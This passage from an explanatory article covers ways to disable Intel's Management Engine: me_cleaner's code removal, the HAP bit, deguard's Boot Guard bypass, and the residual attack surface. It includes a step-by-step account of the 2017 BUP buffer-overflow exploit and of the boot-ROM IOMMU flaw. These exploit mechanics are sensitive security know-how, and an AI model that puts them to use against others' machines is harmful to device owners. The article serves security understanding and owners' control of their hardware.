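4. It reads the list of modules in FTPR and overwrites those that the hardware does not need.
5. If the user wishes, it moves FTPR towards the start of the region and cuts off the empty space behind it.
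6. It checks that Intel's signature on FTPR is still valid.

The fourth step was the hardest to program for versions 6 to 10, because Intel compressed the modules in two ways. A module compressed with the LZMA method occupies one continuous stretch of the flash chip, so the script can fill it with FF. The Huffman method splits a module into small chunks, and all the modules compressed this way share one table of chunk positions. Hudson had not managed to remove any of these modules individually.

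Corna worked out the shared table from the source code of unhuffme, a program other researchers had written to unpack ME firmware. The script now identifies the chunks that belong to essential modules and overwrites the others. He tested this on the FTCS module because its name sounded the least important, and the laptop still started.

Corna eventually needed only two modules, BUP and ROMP. Skochinsky and Corna say that BUP, the bring-up module, turns off the 30-minute timer. This explains why Hudson's laptop kept running. ROMP seems to contain configuration data that BUP reads.

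### Correcting the checksum

A checksum is a number used to detect accidental damage to data. Unlike a signature, it requires no secret key, so anyone who changes the data can recalculate it.

The checksum of the partition table is a single byte. In versions 6 to 10, it must make the first 48 bytes of the region add up to a multiple of 256. (In version 11 the sum covers 32 bytes.) If S is the sum of all the other bytes, the checksum C is

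C = (256 − (S mod 256)) mod 256

where "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256.

Suppose the other 47 bytes add up to 3,000. Dividing by 256 leaves a remainder of 184, so the checksum is 256 − 184 = 72, and the total is 3,072, or 12 × 256. The script then reduces the number of partitions from 13 to 1, which lowers the sum by 12, and clears a flag for a data partition it has deleted, which lowers the sum by 1. The other bytes now add up to 2,987. The remainder is 171, so the script writes 85 as the new checksum, and the total is again 3,072.

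The entries for the individual partitions come after these 48 bytes, so the checksum does not cover the partitions' names, positions or sizes. The script can change them without recalculating the checksum.

### Why Intel's signature stays valid

Intel signs each partition separately and does not sign the partition table, so me_cleaner can delete a whole partition along with its signature. This does not affect the signature on FTPR, and no signed list exists to show that the other partitions are missing.

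Inside FTPR, the signature covers a manifest, which is a list of the modules. In versions 6 to 10, the manifest gives each module's name, position, size, type of compression and hash. Intel has signed this list of hashes, not the code itself. The difference determines what an outsider can do:

- If he alters a module, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.
- If he also changes the hash in the manifest, Intel's signature becomes invalid, and he cannot create a new one.
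- If he overwrites a module and leaves the manifest alone, the signature remains valid. The module's hash is now wrong, but this matters only if the engine tries to load the module.

Tests on real machines support the last point. Skochinsky and Corna read the engine's status on a ThinkPad X220t after deleting the code. The status showed an "image failure" at the stage where the engine would have loaded its kernel, the core of its operating system. BUP had started the hardware by then, so the laptop still worked.

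Version 11 adds another level of hashing. The signed manifest contains the hash of a small metadata file for each module, and the metadata file contains the hash of the module. me_cleaner keeps the manifest and every metadata file, including those of the modules it deletes.

The signature scheme keeps foreign code off the engine, as Intel intended, but it does not ensure that all of Intel's code is present. Intel could have signed a list of required partitions, or programmed BUP to stop the computer if the kernel was missing. me_cleaner works because Intel did neither in these versions. The script does not let users add their own code.

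### Moving what remains

On Hudson's X230, FTPR began 1.5 MiB (about 1.57 million bytes) after the start of the ME region. The deletions left the space before it empty but unusable. Hudson and Corna both tried to move the partition and failed, even when they entered its new position in the table.

The cause was the table of compressed chunks inside FTPR. Some positions in it are measured from the start of the whole ME region, so they were wrong as soon as the partition moved. The signature does not cover these positions, so Corna could correct them, though it took many attempts and bricked several laptops. If FTPR moves a million bytes closer to the start of the region, the script subtracts a million from each of them. In version 11, the script only has to change FTPR's entry in the partition table.

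The script then rounds the size up to a multiple of 4 KiB and leaves four more 4 KiB blocks free, possibly as a precaution. Hudson had noticed that the engine seemed to write to its region at every start, and one of Corna's laptops had failed after he cut the region to its exact minimum size, although he was not sure that the cut had caused the failure.

Finally, the script can produce a new flash descriptor that moves the boundary between the regions and gives the free space to the BIOS. It can also change the descriptor to remove the engine's permission to read or write the other regions of the flash chip.

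### How much code is left

Skochinsky and Corna give these sizes for the firmware before and after the script has run:

| | ME 6 to 10 | ME 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules that remain | ROMP, BUP | rbe, kernel, syslib, bup |
| Original size without AMT | 1.5 MiB | 2 MiB |
| Original size with AMT | 5 MiB | 6.6 MiB |
| Size afterwards | 84 KiB | 330 KiB |
| Share of the AMT version left | 1.6% | 4.9% |

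The extra modules in version 11 are an early loader (rbe), the kernel and a library that other modules use. Corna found by trial that the computer would not start correctly without them. The result is weaker than on older machines, where the script removes the kernel, because a neutered ME 11 still has the core of a working operating system. Dasharo's developers say that some machines with version 11 also need a data partition called MFS, which contains settings for the clocks and the connections to graphics cards and other devices. The script has an option to keep it.

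Some machines with ME version 6 have a small firmware called Ignition, which lacks the usual applications. These machines need no ME code at all, so when me_cleaner recognises Ignition, it overwrites the entire ME region.

Other accounts give different sizes, partly because of rounding. Corna's introduction to the script gives about 90 kB for older ME versions and 300 kB for version 11. The script's age matters more, because an early version of *me_cleaner* could delete partitions from ME 11 but not modules. It left the whole of FTPR in place, so sizes measured at that time are probably larger.

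A newer version of me_cleaner could remove much more of the firmware. In *ThinkPad X230 with working truncated ME and 11 MB space for payload* (2017), Marek Behun reported reducing the engine's firmware to 828 KiB with an old copy of the script. Another user, persmule, replied that the latest one left 96 KiB. The 96 KiB firmware worked, but the first start took three to five minutes while the machine calibrated its memory. Later starts took less than a second longer than usual.

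### Installing the result

The script runs with a single command, but reading the firmware from the computer and writing the modified version back is harder, because most machines do not let the operating system write to the ME region. The owner usually has to open the case and connect the flash chip to an external programmer, which can be a dedicated device or a small Linux computer with the right connector.

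Corna's manual page for *me_cleaner* (2018) warns that the procedure can easily lead to a dead PC. An owner who has saved a copy of the original firmware can normally write it back, but this also requires the programmer, because a dead PC cannot rewrite its own firmware.

The manual lists successful tests on Intel processors from Nehalem to Kaby Lake, with ME versions 6 to 11, and on one family of low-power chips. Corna thought the script worked at least up to Coffee Lake, the current generation when he wrote the manual. The script may not work on every model in a supported generation, because computer makers build their own BIOSes. On some boards, the BIOS fails to start without complete ME firmware. On others, the owner may see a warning or a slower start, and on a few machines the BIOS automatically restores the deleted code.

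### Boot Guard

An owner whose BIOS does not accept a neutered ME could replace that BIOS with coreboot, unless the maker has enabled Boot Guard. Boot Guard can run in a measured mode, where it only records a hash of the BIOS, or a verified mode, where it enforces the maker's signature. me_cleaner has no effect on verified mode, because the maker's settings are in fuses, not the flash chip. The space the script frees is also of little use on a machine in verified mode, since the owner cannot fill it with their own firmware. Because the ME carries out part of the Boot Guard check, a neutered engine may not work on such a machine.

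A tool called deguard now gets around this on some machines. The coreboot developer Mate Kukri wrote it while adapting coreboot to the Lenovo ThinkPad T480 and the Dell OptiPlex 3050 Micro. coreboot's *Intel BootGuard bypass on Skylake/Kabylake* explains that deguard relies on one of the ME 11 flaws that Intel disclosed in November 2017. Intel has fixed the flaw in newer firmware, but chipsets of that generation still accept the older, correctly signed firmware from anyone who can write to the flash chip directly.

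The deguard tool uses this flaw to replace the engine's working copy of the Boot Guard settings before the check runs. The fuses do not change, but the computer behaves as if the maker had never set them. Libreboot includes deguard in its releases and runs me_cleaner on the same firmware, so the owner gets both a free BIOS and a reduced ME.

deguard differs from me_cleaner in an important way. me_cleaner leaves Intel's protections intact and makes use of something they never covered. deguard breaks one of them, and the owner has to run old firmware with a known vulnerability to benefit from it. An intruder who could open the case might use the same flaw to install a hostile BIOS. Libreboot's developers accept this trade. They regard Boot Guard as an attack on free software, because the maker holds the key and the owner does not, and they recommend write-protecting the flash chip instead.

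The method also works only on ME 11, the generation of the engine in Skylake, Kaby Lake and related machines, and not on ME 12.

### The project since 2018

By 2025, Corna's original script had not changed in seven years. In *A simple question about the me_cleaner*, published that year, the firmware developer Daniel Maslowski described me_cleaner as an old, little-maintained script that supports only some older chipsets and exists in various copies.

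Other programmers have adapted copies of me_cleaner to newer machines, mostly to set the HAP bit, which halts the engine after startup, rather than to delete code. Larabel (2019) reported on an early patch of this kind in *It's Becoming Possible To Soft-Disable Intel ME 12 On Newer Motherboards*. Intel had changed the firmware format and moved the bit, so the script had to look for it elsewhere. A copy on GitHub, last updated in March 2026, corrects the bit's position for ME versions 12 to 18, which cover Intel's 8th to 14th processor generations.

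Maslowski began a replacement in 2025 with a grant from the Open Source Firmware Foundation. In *Intel Firmware Tooling* (2025), a talk for Dasharo's developers, he argued that work on open-source tools had stalled while Intel's platforms kept changing, and that Intel offered its own tools only to customers and without source code. He published the first version of the replacement, *intel_fw* (2025), that November.

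The new program separates analyzing a firmware image from modifying it. According to the new program's documentation, me_cleaner mixes the two, so users can't easily tell beforehand exactly what the script will do. The project's task list shows that the new program produces the same output as me_cleaner for the ThinkPad X230 and X270, but does not yet have all of me_cleaner's functions.

Maslowski has also looked at other programmers' attempts to delete code on newer platforms. He expects drawbacks because the engine has become a core part of how these machines start and manage power. For example, deleting its code would break S0ix, the low-power standby state of modern laptops. A user on the forum of the laptop maker Purism asked, in the thread *Any use of ME-Cleaner on i9 14th gen CPUs*, whether me_cleaner could still remove most of the engine's firmware on the newest Core i9 processors.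 Another user replied that the HAP bit was the most anyone could hope for on recent Intel generations.

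## What is the High Assurance Platform switch, and how was it found?

The High Assurance Platform (HAP) bit is a setting in the flash descriptor that makes Management Engine version 11 and later halt after starting the hardware. It is named after a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for computers that handle secret and unclassified data on the same machine. Intel never documented the bit. Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies announced on 28 August 2017 that they had found it. Until then, owners who wanted to stop the engine had to delete its code with me_cleaner.

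### Reading the ME 11 firmware

The researchers first had to unpack the firmware. Intel had compressed the program modules with Huffman coding, which replaces common values with short strings of bits and rare values with longer ones. Decoding them requires a table that matches codes to values. If the table assigns 0 to A, 10 to B and 11 to C, for example, the bits 01011 mean ABC. Without the table, a reader cannot tell where one code ends and the next begins. Intel had not published its tables for ME 11, but Positive Technologies recovered them and released unME11, a program that unpacks the modules.

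The researchers found the bit in Intel's software for computer makers. One of these programs, the Flash Image Tool, sets options in the ME firmware before a machine is sold. Intel does not give the tool to the public, but copies are easy to find online. The researchers extracted many configuration files from these programs. The files describe the layout of the firmware and the chipset's "straps", which are hardware settings stored in the flash descriptor. One field was named "reserve_hap", and its comment read "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable".

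The researchers searched the web and found slides about the NSA programme. They then set the bit to see what would happen. The computer started, and MEInfo, a program that displays the engine's status, showed "Alt Disable Mode". The engine no longer responded to commands or to requests from the operating system.

To find out what this status meant, the researchers looked at the module that sets it, BUP (bring-up), most of which they had already analysed.

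### Where the bit takes effect

BUP is the first process that the ME's kernel starts. It works through five main stages:

1. BUP reads its configuration and asks the chipset's power management controller why the machine is starting, for example because someone pressed the power button or woke it from sleep. The firmware has a normal mode and seven service modes, including HAP, in which the engine's main functions stay off.
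2. BUP sets up the clocks and Boot Guard, and begins checking whether the main processor has started.
3. The power management controller confirms that the main processor is running. From now on, BUP also watches for requests to restart the machine or shut it down.
4. BUP initialises the engine's internal hardware. It then waits for the BIOS to report that main memory is working and that part of it is reserved for the engine.
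5. In normal mode, BUP starts the engine's other processes from a signed list. In HAP mode, it enters a loop instead.

BUP leaves the loop only when the power management controller sends it a message, such as a request to restart. The PC can work normally in the meantime because BUP has already done what was needed to start it.

The signed list marks some processes as essential. In normal mode, the machine does not start if one of these fails. The last of them, LOADMGR, starts the remaining processes and skips any that are missing. The researchers realised that an owner could therefore delete everything that only LOADMGR needs. With the HAP bit set, BUP never starts the processes on the list, so the owner can also delete the essential ones and keep only the four modules that me_cleaner leaves on ME 11.

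### Can the engine start again by itself?

Ermolov and Goryachy gave three reasons for believing that the bit stops the engine early and that the engine cannot leave this state:

- The disassembled code shows BUP entering the loop.
- The engine did not crash when they set the bit and removed modules that it normally needs.
- They found no code in rbe, kernel or syslib that could take the engine out of HAP mode.

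The researchers could not read the chipset's internal ROM, which contains the first code to run. But some pre-release versions of the firmware contain a section called ROMB, which seems to duplicate that code, and they found no way to exit HAP mode there either.

The experiment with missing modules is the most convincing of the three reasons because it does not depend on reading every line of code correctly. The search for an exit is weaker because the researchers could have overlooked something, and the ROM in a finished chip might differ from the pre-release copy. Even if a hidden exit did exist, an engine with only four modules left would have little to start. The bit does not protect against flaws in the code that runs before the loop.

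### An open question about Boot Guard

When HAP mode is on, BUP also sets an extra bit in the policy for Boot Guard, which checks the BIOS. The researchers could not find out what this bit controls, and Corna (2018), in *HAP AltMeDisable bit*, still described its effect as unknown. An owner who turns off the engine might also be weakening Boot Guard's protection of the BIOS.

A user on the forum of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, later wrote that the developers of Dasharo and the laptop maker NovaCustom had found that Boot Guard fails if the HAP bit is set. The claim, made in the thread *Intel ME Neuter vs. HAP Bit Switch vs. RISC-V vs. ARM (Rockchip)*, is second-hand, and the user may have misunderstood a different problem.

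3mdeb, the firmware company that develops Dasharo, explains that problem in *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025). When a maker fuses Boot Guard's settings, this also permanently locks the flash descriptor against changes from the machine itself. The HAP bit is in the descriptor, so the firmware can no longer switch it on. An external flash programmer can still change the descriptor "to a degree". The lock makes it hard to combine Boot Guard with the HAP bit, but it does not explain what the extra policy bit does.

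### The NSA's High Assurance Platform programme

Intelligence agencies traditionally gave their staff a separate computer for each level of classified data. In 1999 an NSA research laboratory began a project called NetTop to test whether one machine could replace several. According to Washington Technology's *Secret sharers gain security, time* (2008), the High Assurance Platform (HAP) programme grew out of NetTop, and the defence contractor General Dynamics helped to develop HAP.

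Both projects relied on virtualisation, in which one computer runs several virtual machines that behave like separate PCs. One virtual machine could connect to an unclassified network while another handled secret data. *High Assurance Platform (HAP) High Assurance Challenges* (Dobry, 2009), the slides that the researchers found, lists two main purposes: to give users access to several networks from a single workstation, and to let them move data safely between those networks. The NSA wanted to use commercial hardware wherever possible, and Dell was already selling a workstation based on the first release.

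Dark Reading's *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development* describes how a HAP workstation proved that nobody had tampered with it:

1. Before the workstation joined the network, staff recorded measurements of its approved state, including its BIOS configuration, on a server.
2. Each time the workstation started, it stored new measurements in its TPM.
3. When it connected to the network, the server compared the new measurements with the approved ones.

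The workstations also used Intel features to protect memory and to isolate the devices connected to the computer.

Some of the programme's early test machines took 40 minutes to start. General Dynamics and the government spent 18 months getting one system through certification, by which time its components were a generation old. The NSA stopped new development after two releases and dropped a planned third because commercial products had begun to offer similar features.

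The NSA was winding down the programme several years before the first ME 11 chipsets appeared in 2015. Intel has not explained why the new engine still had a switch named after the programme. Older versions of the ME have a similar switch, so Intel may have carried the function over when it redesigned the engine.

### What the switch shows about government distrust

Positive Technologies told Intel about its findings before publication and printed the company's reply. Intel said it sometimes looks at changing or disabling features for customers with special requirements, and that equipment manufacturers had asked for this change to support "their customer's evaluation" of the HAP programme. Intel ended with the same warning about limited testing and lack of official support that it gave The Register.

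Some people concluded that the NSA distrusted the engine. In a coreboot mailing-list thread about the Positive Technologies article, Timothy Pearson of Raptor Engineering wrote that the agency "basically admits that the ME can't be trusted". Ermolov and Goryachy, more cautiously, thought the switch met a typical requirement of government agencies to reduce the risk of data leaking through side channels.

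A likely reason to turn the engine off on a HAP workstation is that a flaw in it could undermine the separation between secret and unclassified work. The engine operates outside the virtual machines and can copy data from the main memory they all share. This reason is an inference, because Intel's statement does not name the customer or explain the request, and the text of Dobry's slides does not mention the ME.

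The NSA was not opposed to remote management in general. Dobry lists remote administration among the goals for the third release, and an NSA page on the programme describes secure management of an organisation's computers as a useful advance in commercial hardware. The agency was also cautious about more than Intel's engine, and its *HAP Brochure* assumes that no device can be trusted until a hardware-based measurement confirms that it is safe.

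The switch is good evidence that at least one customer evaluating computers for sensitive work wanted most of the engine turned off, and that Intel thought the request important enough to change its product. It does not show that the NSA knew of a particular flaw, so Pearson's conclusion goes too far.

### The AltMeDisable bit

ME versions before 11 have a similar setting called AltMeDisable. Corna credits Igor Skochinsky with discovering it and says it has the same effect as the HAP bit.

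A patch by Xie for ifdtool, coreboot's program for editing flash descriptors, places HAP at bit 16 of strap 0 and AltMeDisable at bit 7 of strap 10. Each strap is a 32-bit number whose bits control separate hardware options. Changing bit 16 from 0 to 1 adds 2¹⁶, or 65,536, to the number, and changing bit 7 from 0 to 1 adds 2⁷, or 128.

There is less evidence about how AltMeDisable works. In a mailing-list exchange with Pearson (2017), Youness Alaoui said he was not sure exactly what it did and that nobody had researched it specifically. The analysis of ME 11 does not settle the question, because BUP loads after the kernel on ME 11 but before it on ME 10 and earlier. coreboot's instructions for computers with Intel's Sandy Bridge processors nevertheless use AltMeDisable together with code removal.

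### Setting the bit compared with neutering

Setting the HAP or AltMeDisable bit stops the engine at about the same point as neutering does, but the two methods change different parts of the flash chip.

| | Setting the bit | Neutering |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One bit in the flash descriptor | Most of the ME region |
| ME code left in the flash chip | All of it | A few modules |
| Status reported to the BIOS | Alt Disable Mode | Normal, with an image failure |
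| Space freed for other firmware | None | Up to several megabytes |
| How to undo it | Clear the bit | Restore a saved copy of the firmware |

Corna did not think neutering was a "clean" solution, because it makes the engine hang in a way that Intel probably never planned. Intel itself created the bit, and BIOSes seem to handle the resulting status better. The advantage of neutering is that the deleted code can't run even if someone clears the bit.

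Positive Technologies found that neutering could also disable ME 11 by accident. me_cleaner deletes the engine's file system, so BUP cannot read a settings file called cfg_rules. The researchers believe that this file contains a flag that controls whether BUP enters a "temporary disable" mode. The flag is zero until BUP reads the file, and BUP turns the engine off when the flag is zero. This does not work with the server version, where the flag is always one, or with the mobile version, which ignores the flag.

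me_cleaner can use either method or both. Corna recommended trying both together first, then code removal alone, and the bit alone as a last resort. Not every machine suits that order. On one Acer desktop with ME 11.8, whose owner describes the tests in Realm of Espionage's *Acer Aspire TC-780*, the bit alone worked, but adding code removal made the Windows 10 installer crash.

Even setting the bit alone can cause trouble for owners who use ME functions. For example, BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, often relies on the ME's firmware TPM. *How to Disable Intel ME on Intel NUCs*, a guide for Intel's small desktop computers, tells readers to suspend BitLocker before installing the modified descriptor.

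### Does the bit work on later generations?

Owners have no established way to neuter ME 12 or later, so they depend more on the bit, but Intel has moved it. Larabel expected the first patch for ME 12 to work on all of Intel's 300 Series chipsets, which suggested that the bit had a single new position across that family. Locating it became more complicated with the 10th processor generation. In the Purism forum thread *ME_Cleaner and new CPUs*, a Purism firmware developer who posts as MrChromebox says that the position now depends on the particular Intel product. He sets the bit by hand with a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes.

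Intel's older configuration files identify the bit by name, but later ones call it only "reserved", according to Platform System Interface's *Knowledge on Firmware Images for Intel Platforms*. The page advises readers to make an educated guess from the neighbouring bits. A wrong guess could change an unrelated hardware setting and leave the computer unable to start.

The March 2026 copy of me_cleaner on GitHub would remove this guesswork for ME 12 to 18 if its positions and its automatic detection of the chipset type are reliable, but its description gives no test results. People using other methods have tested some of the same generations:

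| ME version | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Purism Librem 14 laptop | The bit disables the ME |
| 15 | NovaCustom NV4x laptop with Dasharo firmware | The bit seems to work, but sleep does not work properly |
| 16 | MSI Z690 desktop board with Dasharo firmware | The computer starts, and Linux no longer detects the ME |
| 16 | MSI Z690 desktop board with MSI's own firmware | The computer restarts in a loop |

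MrChromebox reported the first result. The others come from Dasharo's *Software ME disable and HAP bit in BIOS setup*, a discussion among developers and users. One participant worked out a likely position for the HAP bit on the Z690 board from a copy of the firmware, and the board's owner tested it by rewriting only the flash descriptor. Someone else had already tried the same position with MSI's firmware, which led to the restart loop. Participants suspected that MSI's firmware performs an additional check but did not confirm this.

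These results show that the bit still worked on several chips up to ME 16, but they include no successful test on ME 17 or 18 and do not show whether the March 2026 script finds the bit correctly. NovaCustom has since added the option to its laptops with 12th-generation processors, and Dasharo publishes a set of tests for the function. One test checks that a device in a PCIe 5.0 slot, such as a graphics card, still works on Alder Lake or newer machines when the ME is off. Dasharo keeps its own copy of the firmware that the slot needs for this.

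Researchers found the loop in ME 11 by reading its code, while testers of newer versions mostly checked whether the engine's interface had disappeared from the operating system or what status the engine reported. It is reasonable to think the bit still works the same way, but these checks alone cannot prove it.

On laptops, the usual drawback is poorer sleep. The NovaCustom NV4x could no longer enter its deepest idle state, so it used a lot of power while suspended. A user in the Qubes OS thread *Disabling intel ME* warned that the bit breaks the S0ix standby state on modern laptops, apparently without the owner being notified. Another user suspected that Boot Guard would stop the bit from working on ThinkPads with Intel processors newer than the 8th generation, but had not finished testing.

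## How much of a disabled Management Engine still runs?

On ME version 6 and later, every method of disabling the engine leaves its ROM and its bring-up module (BUP) running each time the computer starts. On ME 11, the kernel also keeps running after the engine has halted. Owners can erase the firmware completely only on ME versions 1 to 5. Researchers have found serious flaws in the remaining code.

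### From AMT off to full removal

The table lists the states from weakest to strongest.

| State | ME code that runs | For how long | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT turned off in the settings | Nearly all of it | Whenever the engine is awake | Anyone who can change the AMT settings |
| Soft-disabling | The start-up code, and possibly more | Until the BIOS enables the engine again | The BIOS, with one message |
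| HAP bit (ME 11 and later) | ROM, rbe, kernel, syslib and BUP | BUP starts the hardware, then waits in a loop until the PC restarts or shuts down | Anyone who can rewrite the flash descriptor |
| Neutering | The same on ME 11; ROM and BUP on ME 6 to 10 | Until the engine stops for lack of code or settings | Anyone who can rewrite the ME region and has a full copy of the firmware |
| HAP bit and neutering together | The same as with the HAP bit | The same as with the HAP bit | Anyone who can rewrite both parts of the chip |
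| Full removal (ME 1 to 5) | At most the ROM | No firmware remains for it to load | Anyone who can rewrite the flash chip |

Turning AMT off stops the remote-administration service but leaves the engine running. An intruder who already controls the engine can turn AMT back on. In their slides for *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, Ermolov and Goryachy report switching on AMT in a PC without vPro, Intel's brand for the business machines that support it.

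The HAP bit and neutering are harder to rank. Purism, which uses both on its Skylake laptops, understood from the published research that the bit stops the engine slightly earlier, so a little less code runs. Neutering removes code, so less is left that someone could start later. On Purism's machines, BUP makes up half of the 360 KB that remain.

As Positive Technologies found, the start-up code also runs when the PC wakes from sleep or the engine alone restarts.

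### Soft-disabling

According to Dasharo, the "Disable ME" option in a commercial BIOS usually means soft-disabling. The BIOS sends the engine one of two messages, SET_ME_DISABLE or HMRFPO_ENABLE, over HECI, the channel between the main processor and the ME. The engine then stays inactive until a matching message enables it. Soft-disabling requires the engine's complete firmware, and the engine presumably has to keep listening for the enabling message.

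HMRFPO_ENABLE also opens the ME region of the flash chip to writing, as Ermolov and Goryachy explain in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*. A BIOS that uses this message to reduce the engine's activity may therefore make the engine's firmware easier to change.

NovaCustom's *Introducing the ‘Intel ME disabling’ feature* describes soft-disabling as partial, with some functions still active, but does not name them. The laptop maker was promoting the HAP bit as a better alternative. A user in the Qubes OS thread *Intel ME Neuter vs. HAP Bit Switch vs. RISC-V vs. ARM (Rockchip)* gives a more specific reason to think that the HAP bit disables the ME more fully. He writes that NovaCustom and Dasharo could not update the ME firmware reliably unless they set the bit first. Both this and his claim that Boot Guard works with soft-disabling but fails with the HAP bit are second-hand.

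Soft-disabling can still be useful alongside other methods. Libreboot's founder, Rowe, made it the default on a group of Dell Latitude laptops that also get me_cleaner and the disabling bit. She called it "just another layer of disablement" and noted that it takes effect even if the ME region is unaltered.

Some BIOSes make the HAP bit almost as easy to reverse. Dasharo offers both methods in the same menu. ThinkPenguin's *Penguin Mega Documentation On Re-enabling Intel Management Engine* tells owners to open that menu, change the setting from HAP to "Enabled", save and restart. Anyone at the keyboard could do the same on a machine without a BIOS password.

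### The flaws of November 2017

On 20 November 2017, Intel (2017) published security advisory INTEL-SA-00086, which covers eight flaws. Ermolov and Goryachy had reported the first on 27 June, two months before they announced the HAP bit, and Intel then reviewed its firmware and found more. The scores below are Intel's, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Flaws | Problem | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-5705, 5706 and 5707 | Buffer overflows that let an attacker run code on the ME and on its server and mobile versions | 8.2 |
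| CVE-2017-5708, 5709 and 5710 | A process can reach data that it has no right to read | 7.5 |
| CVE-2017-5711 | Buffer overflows in AMT, for an attacker with local access | 6.7 |
| CVE-2017-5712 | Buffer overflow in AMT, for a remote attacker with an administrator's login | 7.2 |

The engine does not run AMT when the HAP bit is set, so the bit should protect against the last two, but it does not protect against the first group. Intel's advisory places those overflows in the "kernel", but Ermolov and Goryachy traced the one they exploited to BUP.

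A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into a piece of memory than it has set aside. In BUP, the attack works like this:

1. BUP prepares the Trace Hub, a debugging device, and reads its settings from a file called `ct`. Intel does not sign this file, so the attacker can replace it.
2. BUP sets aside 808 bytes but copies the whole file, whatever its length. A longer file spills into the memory beyond.
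3. BUP copies the file in blocks of 64 bytes. One block overwrites a pointer that determines where BUP puts the data it reads. The next block then goes to an address that the attacker has chosen.
4. The attacker uses this to change a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when a function ends.
5. The new address leads to fragments of Intel's own code. Run in the right order, they load the attacker's program and start it with the highest privileges.

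As a defence, Intel made the engine put a random number next to the return address of each protected function and stop the process if the number has changed by the time the function ends. The attack takes control before BUP reaches that check. Intel also prevented the processor from running code in this part of memory, so the attacker has to reuse fragments of existing code.

The attacker's file stays in the flash chip, so the infection can survive a restart, unlike the 2009 rootkit that infected the ME through main memory. Ermolov and Goryachy used their access to open a debugging connection to the ME's processor, which let them read the memory of every ME process and control about 50 chipset devices that only the ME can fully reach.

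### What access does an attacker need?

To exploit the flaw in BUP, an attacker must be able to write to the ME's part of the flash chip. If the computer's maker has locked the flash descriptor, Intel says writing to it requires physical access and an external programmer. If the maker has not, malicious software that controls the Windows or Linux kernel can do it. Makers are supposed to block such access, but Ermolov and Goryachy write that many don't.

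They thought a remote attack was possible under four conditions: AMT is active, the attacker has its password or can bypass it, the attacker can get into the BIOS settings, and those settings include an option to unlock the ME region. AMT is not active on a halted or neutered engine, so the first condition is not met.

Disabling the engine achieves much less against an attacker who can already write to the chip. According to the slides, "HAP is no cure-all" for these flaws, because the vulnerable code runs before BUP enters its loop. Deleting the `ct` file and the engine's file system does not help much either, since the attacker can restore both.

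Reducing the firmware with me_cleaner does not remove the flaw CVE-2017-5705. Deguard, which bypasses Boot Guard, exploits that flaw in firmware that Libreboot has already run through me_cleaner.

Intel fixed the flaws in new firmware but planned no update for ME versions 6 and 7. On ME 11, an attacker with a flash programmer can undo the update by reinstalling the old firmware. Intel later added hardware protection against such downgrades, but the Skylake and Kaby Lake chipsets lack it.

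### The flaw in the boot ROM

CVE-2019-0090 affects code that runs even earlier. The ME has a hardware unit, the IOMMU, that controls which other parts of the chipset may copy data into or out of the engine's memory. On affected chipsets, the IOMMU is off when the engine starts. Intel (2020) describes a gap of several hundred microseconds before the ROM turns it on. During that gap, another device in the chipset could read the engine's memory, or change it and take control of the ROM program.

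Positive Technologies did this on a PC with an Intel Cannon Point chipset. The researchers chose one whose maker had not completed Intel's final locking steps. They loaded their own firmware into the Integrated Sensor Hub, a small processor for motion and light sensors, then reset the ME or waited for it to wake from its low-power state. On a properly locked machine, an attacker would first need a flaw in the sensor hub's firmware, or some other way to make a device copy data at the right moment.

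An attacker would want the chipset key, because the engine derives its other keys from it. According to Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, an attacker who extracts it could decrypt data on the computer or make another machine pass for the victim's. Ermolov gives a stolen laptop and a dishonest supplier as examples. The same key would also help attackers get around copy protection on their own PCs.

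SecurityWeek reports that Intel first learned of the flaw from a partner and published an advisory in May 2019, and that Positive Technologies later found it independently. Positive Technologies said no firmware update could fix it. Intel agrees in its paper that the ROM in these chipsets has no patch mechanism, so the faulty code remains, but says updated firmware blocks the known attacks by stopping the dangerous transfers before the engine resets or sleeps. Intel says this protection does not cover an attacker who can reinstall old firmware. Ice Lake, Comet Lake and several other newer platforms have the IOMMU on from the start.

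No off switch stops the ROM from running, so none removes the flaw in it. It is unclear whether halting the ME makes an attack easier or harder. The sensor hub gets its firmware through the ME, so a halted ME may never load a malicious version. But Intel's workaround is in the ME firmware, and an owner who halts or deletes most of that firmware might lose the workaround. An attacker would have fewer secrets to steal, since a halted ME no longer protects disk-encryption keys or AMT passwords.

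Intel says that a correctly configured operating system can keep even a compromised ME out of the main system's memory by using VT-d, a feature that restricts which memory each device can access.

### "Limited" or "disabled"?

In a discussion of the HAP bit on coreboot's mailing list on 8 December 2017, Pearson wrote that the ME was "limited but NOT disabled". He thought the remaining code was still open to attack, and he said the same of AMD's PSP. Laptop makers had begun to describe the engine as disabled, so the wording mattered to buyers as well as programmers.

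Youness Alaoui, who had worked on disabling the engine for Purism, replied on the list that Pearson was describing an engine that had been "removed". He considered the ME disabled because it stopped during start-up, did nothing afterwards and ignored messages from the main processor. He also said it never started its kernel. Pearson asked for proof that the kernel was halted, since Positive Technologies had found that the kernel starts BUP on Skylake machines.

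Alaoui checked and admitted the mistake in his answer to Pearson (2017). He had been thinking of ME 10 and earlier, where BUP can stop before the kernel loads, and he agreed that the kernel keeps running on ME 11.

He still defended the word "disable", arguing that a kernel with no processes to serve was irrelevant and that the consumer version of the ME, which lacks AMT, was a better example of a "limited" engine. He checked several dictionary definitions and found that the halted ME met all of them except "to switch off". He accepted that Pearson could reasonably read the word differently.

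Pearson was right about the code, and Alaoui had a fair point about the functions. An owner who wants to get rid of remote administration and copy protection can call a halted ME disabled without misleading anyone. But the word misleads someone worried about an attacker with access to the flash chip, because the vulnerable code still runs. A user in the Qubes OS forum thread *Discussion on Purism* similarly objected that Purism oversimplified when it described the disabled engine as "completely stopped and non-functional".

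### What can an owner verify?

Owners commonly check the engine with intelmetool, a program from the coreboot project. It reads status values that the ME itself publishes. Skochinsky and Corna compared its output on a ThinkPad X220t after two treatments:

| Status | Code removed | Code removed and AltMeDisable bit set |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware start-up complete | No | No |
| Operating mode | Normal | Debug |
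| Error | Image failure | None |
| Last phase reached | BUP | BUP |
| Detail | Loading the kernel | Straps say the ME is disabled |

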